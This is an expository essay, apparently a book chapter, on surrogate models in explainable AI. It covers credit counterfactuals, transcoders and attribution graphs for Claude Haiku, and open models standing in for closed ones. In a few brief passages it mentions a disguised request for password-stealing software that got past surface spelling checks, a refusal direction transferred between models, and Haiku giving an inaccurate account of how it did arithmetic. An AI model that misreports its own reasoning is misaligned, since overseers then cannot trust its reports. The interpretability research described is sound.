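Some true counterfactuals are useless as advice. If a lender scores the time since an applicant's last bankruptcy, the applicant can only wait. Knowing the reason can still help her challenge the decision, for example if the lender has the wrong date. A lender that mentioned only factors applicants can change might hide the one that decided the case, and Regulation B does not allow it to omit a principal reason because the applicant can't change it.

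Changing an input may also be quite different from making that change in someone's life. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that these counterfactuals cover only the model's features, so they differ from the ones researchers use to assess causality. The calculation above lowers the applicant's debts and holds her income fixed. If she raises the $10,000 by selling the van she uses for work, and her income falls by $5,000 as a result, her score is 40 − 5 = 35 and the lender refuses her again.

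The opposite can happen too. She might borrow $10,000 from her sister to pay off the bank. If the lender doesn't know about the new loan, it will approve her, although she owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay.

### Babic and Cohen's "bait and switch"

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that supporters of explainable AI promise people the reasons behind a decision, but give them a second model built afterwards to agree with the model that made the decision. They call the result "fool's gold".

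They compare it to a court clerk explaining why a judge denied a prisoner parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted the cases just as well.

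Babic and Cohen's main example is an invented law school that admits students by entrance-test score and college grade average. A small neural network makes 6 mistakes on 150 students, and a simple linear rule makes 9. Suppose the school uses the network but explains its decisions with a linear surrogate. An applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the surrogate that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4. This is the same kind of mistake as paying off $7,500 instead of $10,000, and it supports their claim that surrogates can be poor guides to action.

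Babic and Cohen also object that methods such as LIME fit a new surrogate for each applicant. Two applicants who compare their explanations may find that neither surrogate gives the right result for both of them. Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations are insincere by design.

This objection is weaker. With the second invented lender, paying off $1,000 earns more points for someone who owes $20,000 than for someone who owes $10,000, so a lender that gives these two people different weights is telling both the truth. It would mislead them only if it presented either set of weights as applying to everyone.

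The clerk analogy also fits some surrogates better than others. ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores looks for patterns in past cases, as the clerk does. LIME runs the model on altered inputs, which is more like asking the judge how she would have ruled if this prisoner had earned a diploma.

Other scholars doubt that an explanation has to give the actual reasons. Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's view that people need a justification from a decision-maker, meaning reasons acceptable under the community's rules. On this view, a bank that doesn't know which factor led its model to refuse someone could truthfully cite a low income or a poor credit score. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen makes a related argument about human officials. She distinguishes the reasons that justify a decision from the reasons that led to it, and thinks the law rarely needs to require officials to give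 the reasons that led to it.

Babic and Cohen reply that people who want to plan need to know the actual reasons. If one pilot is following another and needs to anticipate when the leader will slow down, a good reason for slowing down doesn't help unless the leader acts on it. Acceptable reasons can also hide discrimination. They imagine a judge who cites lack of remorse when giving Black defendants long sentences but never applies that standard to white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination shows only when someone compares them. Judges may not know their own motives, but a lender can choose a model simple enough for its reasons to be plain.

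In credit, existing law is closer to Babic and Cohen than to Hadfield. The Court of Justice asked for the procedure "actually applied", and US lenders must disclose the factors they actually scored. Hadfield's bank could break Regulation B by naming an acceptable factor and leaving out the principal one. Her view is about what people ought to receive, so this conflict with current law doesn't refute it.

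Babic and Cohen tentatively support banning black boxes where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake, but not everywhere, because a readable model may be less accurate. They do not object to letting people run a model on inputs of their choice, though they expect only limited benefits. In their example, if an applicant with a test score of 175 could try different grade averages on the school's network, she would soon find that she needed about 3.4.

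## Replacement models for the inside of a language model

Loan applicants and journalists have to study a model from outside, but a company that builds a language model can read every number in it. The company can therefore fit a surrogate to the model's internal parts as well as to its final output. It can also change those parts while the model is running to test whether the surrogate follows the same steps as the model. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published the best-known surrogates of this kind in 2025.

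### Layers, activations and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. The numbers it computes for a particular text are its activations. A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then processes each position separately and adds its output to that position's list.

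The MLP's neurons are hard to follow one by one because most respond to many unrelated things. A common theory is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over several neurons.

A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has far more units, called features, and only a few of them are active at once. For an input x, it computes:

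a = JumpReLU(W₁x)

ŷ = W₂a

The first line gives the activation of each feature. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The second line adds up what the active features contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output, plus λ times a penalty for active features. Surrogates are usually fitted this way. Here the black box is one part of the network, and complexity is measured by the number of active features. The 2024 paper *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used transcoders to trace computations through models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

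Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If those texts are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

### The replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7%.

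Replacing the outputs of all the MLPs with the transcoder's outputs produces a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer of the replacement model works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

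As with other surrogates, fidelity depends on the inputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the paper's own prompts. The paper found no circuit of a certain type in the original model and concludes that a poor replacement model can't be the reason. That doesn't follow, because a replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original through different circuits.

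### Making the match exact on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections to the replacement model:

1. They add an error term to each reconstruction, equal to the MLP's real output on that prompt minus the transcoder's output.
2. They copy the original's attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on every other, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the factors that rescale the activations between layers.

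The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms make up any difference. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4, the error term is 1. If the transcoder had output 0, an error term of 5 would have made the match just as exact. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the two models behave identically only on that input.

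The corrections are useful because they make the computation simple enough to draw. With attention and rescaling fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

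Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. They measure what is left with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
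|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw simpler diagrams. They choose not to measure how much of the computation these diagrams cover, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

### Tracing 36 + 59

One of the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* shows how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". It contains two main kinds of path to the answer, 95:

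- Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This diagram has no step for carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. Yet when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

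The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model, Haiku. Haiku has no transcoder features, so they calculated what a group of features contributes to the MLP outputs, reversed the sign of that contribution, put the result into Haiku and ran the model from there.

Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the later features on the last-digit path and left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the approximate-size features disturbed the size path but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence that Haiku computes the approximate size and the last digit partly separately.

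A more detailed interpretation, that removing the 6 makes Haiku add 9 to itself, did less well. It implies that removing the 9 should make Haiku add 6 to itself and answer 92, but Haiku answered 91. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to read too much into the 98.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues give a simpler example, in which Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

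Researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and activated "California" features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

Fidelity could not have provided this evidence, because a replacement model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would match Haiku on the original prompt just as well as one that goes through Texas. The two models predict different results if someone changes the intermediate step but not the prompt. Changing that step applies Woodward's test inside the black box, whereas the auditor in the stroke study could change only the inputs.

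Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the graph primarily explains the substitute model. They accept that the Dallas experiment is a partly independent test of the graph, because the answer comes from Haiku and a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the features still belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing Haiku's activations in the "Texas" direction can change the answer in the expected way, but not how much of Haiku's usual answer depends on that step and how much on the shortcut.

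A single success could be luck, so a success rate is more informative. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a word that could end the second line are sometimes already active at the line break before it. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the second line with the injected word 70% of the time.

### How demanding the interventions are

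Several aspects of these experiments make them easier to pass. The researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal range. For example, they activated the synonym features at six times their usual strength to make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the experiments could not reveal effects that depend on attention.

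If the graph has a direct arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because researchers calculate both the arrow and the effect from the same weights. Researchers therefore need to check whether the effect continues to later features and to the output, and Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. They then made identical changes to both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.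 The agreement got much worse over further layers. The evidence therefore supports single steps in a graph better than the long chains that make the graphs interesting.

Interventions can also show that an active feature isn't a cause of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second does nothing. The second feature turned out to be about the codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed to the code for blue.

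Like the postcode flag in the invented lender's data, the feature for colour codes accompanies the right answer without producing it. The weights between features helped somewhat in distinguishing features that produce the answer from those that only accompany it. Researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rank the features in ten similar groups by how likely each was to be the cause. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also shown which later features each one affects.

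### What the error terms and fixed attention hide

Error terms in an attribution graph contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure how much of the influence on the output they can trace back to the prompt. In one example, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Cross-layer transcoders built with *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, score about 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

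A replacement model can miss the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. The method is likely to be weakest on such unusual prompts, which safety researchers care a lot about.

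Holding attention patterns fixed leaves a different gap in the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, a model predicts "Sally" because attention finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The attribution graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that Haiku picked option B because something marked B as correct, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

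These gaps help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they show what the method can find but not how often it works.

Researchers have since tried to include attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces a readable substitute for attention. Combined with transcoders, this substitute recovered the circuit for the "Aunt Sally" kind of copying in a two-layer model. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the research group OpenMOSS has extended this approach and applied it to the Dallas question in Qwen3-1.7B. Replacing attention makes more of the computation readable, but it adds another part that could work differently from the original.

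*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model itself so that each position draws on fewer others. In the retrained GPT-2, one-sixteenth as many connections between positions account for 90% of the effects between features. This approach resembles Rudin's advice to build a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one, although the retrained GPT-2 is only somewhat more readable.

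### A transcoder that memorises an example

A transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which rules out many alternative ways of reaching the final output. But it can still compute a layer's output differently from the original, as Olah (2025) shows in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

Olah's black box is a layer that gives the absolute value of each number in a list. It does this with two units per number:

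|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Most of the training examples are random lists of numbers between −1 and 1, many of them zero. A transcoder trained on these examples learns almost exactly the same units as the black box.

Olah then makes one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the examples. The black box treats p like any other list and uses three units for it, one for each 1. But the transcoder develops a single feature that recognises p and outputs the whole list:

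output = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here λ and b are learned parameters. Training favors this feature because every active feature adds a penalty, so one active feature adds less penalty than three. The more often p appears and the stronger the penalty, the more likely the feature is to form.

To see how the two computations differ, take λ = 1 and b = 2. For p itself, the feature gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each of the first three places, which is correct. Now lower the first number to 0.9:

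| Input | Black box | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Each output of the black box depends only on its own input, whereas every output of the memorising feature depends on all three inputs. Someone who read the transcoder as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the black box had stored a special case.

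Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, builds this kind of test into training. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes in response to a tiny change in each input. Training adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

penalty = average of ‖J(black box)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

Averaging over random directions v takes much less computation than comparing whole tables. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though some of the remaining features still differed slightly from the black box's units.

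Olah mentions two problems. First, a transcoder might match the Jacobian by using features that change very quickly but are barely active, and so largely escape the penalty for active features. Second, each neuron in a real language model helps represent several concepts, so part of the Jacobian is probably a by-product of this sharing that a transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah asks readers to treat the whole study as preliminary.

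*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests another addition to training, a "bridging loss" that helps a transcoder's output work with the layers after it. Transcoders trained without this loss reproduced the activations closely, but the models containing them gave less accurate outputs. So even a small reconstruction error can make a model's outputs less accurate if later layers are sensitive to it.

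### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping a step in the network's computation. Suppose a network's first layer checks whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and its second layer checks whether both answers are yes. A cross-layer feature can detect a particular combination of a, b, c and d in the first layer and write the final answer into the second layer's output. With a few such features, the transcoder reproduces both layers perfectly, but the graph no longer contains the second step.

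*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small logical network whose real steps the researchers knew. Common penalties for active features can encourage the failure, because an already active feature can write to later layers with little added penalty. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes yield very different explanations of the same behaviour.

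Ameisen and colleagues had recognised the risk. They chose cross-layer transcoders partly because these shorten the average path from prompt to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Much of the reduction comes from merging features that repeat the same information across layers. But for a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, features for the city and the country reinforced each other in the single-layer version and not in the cross-layer one. If that interaction also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

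### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A difference in mechanism that doesn't affect any output on familiar text can still affect outputs on new text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying the attention in small language models, rather than using transcoders, and checking whether the simplified models still made the same predictions.

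Friedman and colleagues' first models learned to close brackets in strings such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the last one that is still open. They reduced the vectors that attention uses for this search to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the original needed.

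Another simplification restricted attention to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Someone relying on the first simplification would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new data, while someone relying on the second would have overestimated it.

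Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention component had its greatest effect when the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier. For those characters, the simplified and original models agreed 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on programming languages not in the training data.

Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. But a transcoder also learns from a limited sample of text, and replacement models substitute for every MLP at once, which leaves more room for such differences. Testing a replacement model on unfamiliar text is much easier than checking its mechanism, and a large gap between its outputs and the original model's would be a useful warning.

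### Descriptions in plain English

In 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that replaces features with sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

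Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the description is true. The second copy could learn to reconstruct an activation from a false sentence, as long as the same sentence always went with the same activation. Fidelity has the same problem, but it may be harder to notice here because people find fluent English convincing.

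Anthropic's researchers intervened on a Claude model that was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the English description of its activation to say "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection between the activation and the output, but they think it remains open whether the activation is a belief or plan, as the description suggests, or something simpler that has the same effect.

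### Transcoder features and ordinary neurons

The strongest challenge to transcoders is that the model's own neurons may work just as well. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two and found neurons clearly worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the comparison with one change. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a simple linear correction for the output. The resulting models' next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models with transcoders, although transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more closely. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

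They also examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

The other features were much less stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders more than once, from different random starting points. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron copies had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the other features. The other features also matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly, so they tended to fail Olah's proposed test. Kaplan and Craver require parts of a model to map onto parts of the mechanism, and so far only the neuron copies have clear counterparts in the network.

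In the same paper, transcoders did best on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature actually responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard test of how well they detect the phrases. Without looking at the texts that activated them most, the researchers might have concluded that neurons represent these phrases nearly as well as transcoders do.

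Neurons are also harder to label because they respond to a mixture of things when they are only moderately active. Researchers still have good reason to start with neurons, at least in later layers, when they want to know which parts of the model produce an output. To find a specific idea, they may still need a transcoder, and should then test the feature on the original model.

Such comparisons would be easier to settle in a language model whose real units are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents one, built so that researchers can check directly which method recovers those units.

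## Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Anthropic could build replacement models for Claude because it has Claude's weights. Outsiders can't do this for Claude or other closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, because they don't have access to the weights. Customers send in text and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Many researchers therefore study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for closed ones.

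An open model standing in for a closed one is an unusual surrogate because it isn't simple and wasn't fitted to the closed model's outputs. Researchers choose it because they can look inside it. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) presents a method that runs only a smaller open model to work out which parts of a prompt mattered to the text a closed model wrote. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate, but to the open model's probabilities. If the two models respond to different parts of the prompt, the linear surrogate's weights describe the open model rather than the closed one.

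### Levels of agreement

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well one language model can stand in for another. They used questions with a fixed set of answers, such as true or false, and summarised a model's response to a prompt x by its log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P("true") − log P("false")

Log-odds of 3 mean that "true" is about 20 times as likely as "false". To find out how much a sentence or word matters, they deleted it and recorded the change, which they call its attribution:

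Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the segment)

They then compared a surrogate S with a target T at several levels. In these formulas, m is a measurement taken inside a model, such as how much attention it gives to a segment.

| Measure | Level | Formula | Needed from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | Observational | r²(ℓₛ, ℓₜ) | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution fidelity | Causal | r²(Δℓₛ, Δℓₜ) | Log-probabilities |
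| Mechanistic fidelity | Structural | r²(mₛ, mₜ) | Internal values |
| Cross-level fidelity | Structural to causal | r²(mₛ, Δℓₜ) | Log-probabilities |

The squared correlation r² is 1 if a straight-line formula converts the surrogate's values exactly into the target's, and 0 if such a formula doesn't help predict them. It ignores scale, so a surrogate that is always half as confident as the target can score 1.

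### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Suppose two models have to decide whether the review "A gripping, tender film" is positive:

| | Log-odds, model A | Log-odds, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 3 | 3 |
| "gripping" deleted | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "tender" deleted | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Both models give a 95% probability that the review is positive. For model A, the attributions are 2.5 for "gripping" and 0.5 for "tender", and for model B they are reversed. A researcher who studied A and concluded that B relied on "gripping" would be wrong, because B would still give a 92% probability without that word.

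Chlenski and colleagues also look at what happens inside a model when they delete a segment. The model's last internal state is a long list of numbers, z, and its log-odds depend on how far z points in a particular direction, v. If a deletion changes z by Δz, then:

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

The magnitude ‖Δz‖ is how far the deletion moves the state. The alignment cos(Δz, v) is how closely that movement follows v, the direction that matters for the answer. A movement at right angles to v has an alignment of 0 and does not affect the answer, however large it is. The length ‖v‖ is fixed for a given model and task.

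In the example, if ‖v‖ is 1 and every deletion moves the state by 10 in both models, the alignments in model A are 0.25 for "gripping" and 0.05 for "tender", and the reverse in model B. The magnitudes are identical, although the models rely on different words.

Normalization adds a complication, because a model rescales its internal state before computing the answer. If h is the state before rescaling, f(h) is the number that divides it, and h′ is the state after the deletion, then:

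Δz = Δh / f(h) + h′ × (f(h′) − f(h)) / (f(h) × f(h′))

The first term is the direct effect of the deletion, and the second is the effect of the changed divisor. Suppose the unscaled state favours "positive" by 6 and the divisor is 2, giving log-odds of 3. A deletion that leaves the 6 unchanged but raises the divisor to 2.4 lowers the log-odds to 2.5. In the models tested, the divisor effect was only 6% to 16% as large as the direct effect, and it opposed the direct effect about half the time.

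### What the comparison found

The eleven models were four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues ran five on their own hardware, where they could measure the models' internal states. They used the other six through an API, a service that runs the model remotely. Three of those six were large Llama models, which are open, but the researchers treated them as closed.

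Their main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two options fills a blank. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models:

| | BoolQ, deleting sentences | BoolQ, deleting words | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
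| Magnitude | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.668 |
| Alignment | 0.201 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Surrogate's attention and target's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Two other benchmarks, ANLI and RACE, have three and four possible answers, so they required a related statistic, but the measures ranked in much the same order. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms guarantees that two models rely on the same parts of the prompt. The clearest example is attention, which the open models distribute very similarly, even though one model's attention is almost useless for predicting which way a deletion will push another model's answer.

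Chlenski and colleagues got a similar result with a different intervention, replacing the instructions at the start of 400 ANLI prompts with ten alternatives. With the new instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the r² between their changes in log-odds was only about 0.10, so even two models from the same company can respond quite differently to the same change.

### How much of the gap is real

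The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes partly from how the scores work. If two models give high log-odds to nearly all the true statements and low log-odds to nearly all the false ones, the r² between their log-odds will be high even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so the split between true and false statements doesn't raise their r² in the same way.

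To check this, Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer. Prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 for true statements and 0.407 for false ones, while attribution fidelity stayed at about 0.43 for both. Among questions that both models answered correctly, prediction fidelity was about 0.2 within each group and attribution fidelity was over 0.5. These results show that a high prediction score is poor evidence of shared reasons, but not that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

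Random variation explains only part of the disagreement about attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, they found that random variation would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. Some of the agreement is trivial, since deleting the question pushes most models away from their original answer. But attribution fidelity was still 0.404 on passage sentences alone, compared with 0.017 after they shuffled the attributions among similar sentences. An open model's attributions therefore help predict which sentences affect another model's answer, but leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

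Much of the agreement on the magnitude of internal changes comes from the instructions, because deleting part of them moves every model's state a long way but barely changes the answer. On passage sentences alone, the agreement falls from 0.843 to 0.599, but the surrogate's magnitudes explain 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, up from 10.8%. The magnitudes still don't indicate which answer a sentence favours.

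### When Qwen can stand in for GPT-4o

Average agreement between an open model and a closed one hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and ranked the BoolQ prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen's answer also most influenced GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Guessing would have identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have identified it 63% of the time.

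Anyone can compute this ranking from the open model alone, and it worked for all six models behind APIs. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help, because a model can be confident without depending on any one sentence.

The method works best on easy cases. Qwen answered "true" to more than four fifths of the top-third prompts, and a true statement in BoolQ usually has one sentence that confirms it, while a false one often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. A surrogate that answers correctly would therefore give an auditor little help in explaining a closed model's mistakes.

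### Transfer between open models

Results are better when researchers can look inside both models and translate between them. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied directions, which are patterns in a model's activations that correlate with some property, such as whether an answer is correct. For each of 110 ordered pairs of open models, they ran both models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and used the map to transfer a direction between them.

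With a map fitted to ordinary questions, the direction carried over to the target model gave only 16% of the improvement that the target's own direction did on ARC, a science test. Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers to the fitting data raised this to 88%. The original data already included 600 ARC questions, but without the answers that the direction is supposed to judge. In the same way, a carried-over direction that makes models refuse requests went from 54% to 102% of the effect of the target's own direction, while random directions had almost no effect. Like other surrogates, the map is reliable only for the kind of input used to fit it.

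Random directions are an important control when testing whether a direction transfers between models. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a similar map to carry a direction for misaligned behaviour from one model family to another. Armstrong and colleagues report that the transferred direction changed behaviour, but that random directions changed it about as much.

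Other results are mixed. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns a single set of features from four models at once, and 88 of 90 features got the same label in all four. But *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that directions for behaviours such as self-correction failed to control another model of similar size. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) takes the safer approach of repeating its LLaMA analysis on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and finds the same overall pattern. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that circuits may differ even between copies of one model trained from different random starting points.

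Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, offer a possible explanation for this mixture. They compared 16 open models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.875 before the layer where a model's activations first show whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process input should carry over, while findings about late reasoning steps probably won't.

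They did not test this by transferring any such findings, and high similarity is weak evidence for it. In the same study, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. Models may also contain shared information without using it. A detector for correct answers trained on one model worked slightly better than chance on others, but removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

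### What queries to the closed model can check

Chlenski and colleagues advise researchers to validate a stand-in at the level of the claim they will use it to support. If the claim is about outputs, prediction fidelity is the right test. If it is about which words mattered, researchers should delete words from the input to both models and compare the effects. Matching effects would not be enough to support a claim about circuits.

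Like the stroke audits, both tests need only queries. But once someone has deleted each sentence from a prompt in turn and run the closed model each time, they know which sentences mattered and don't need the surrogate for that prompt. A surrogate is more useful for saving queries. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a cheap model to discard irrelevant parts of a long prompt, then runs the target model on variations of the rest. The explanation's weights therefore come from the target, although the cheap model may have discarded something that mattered.

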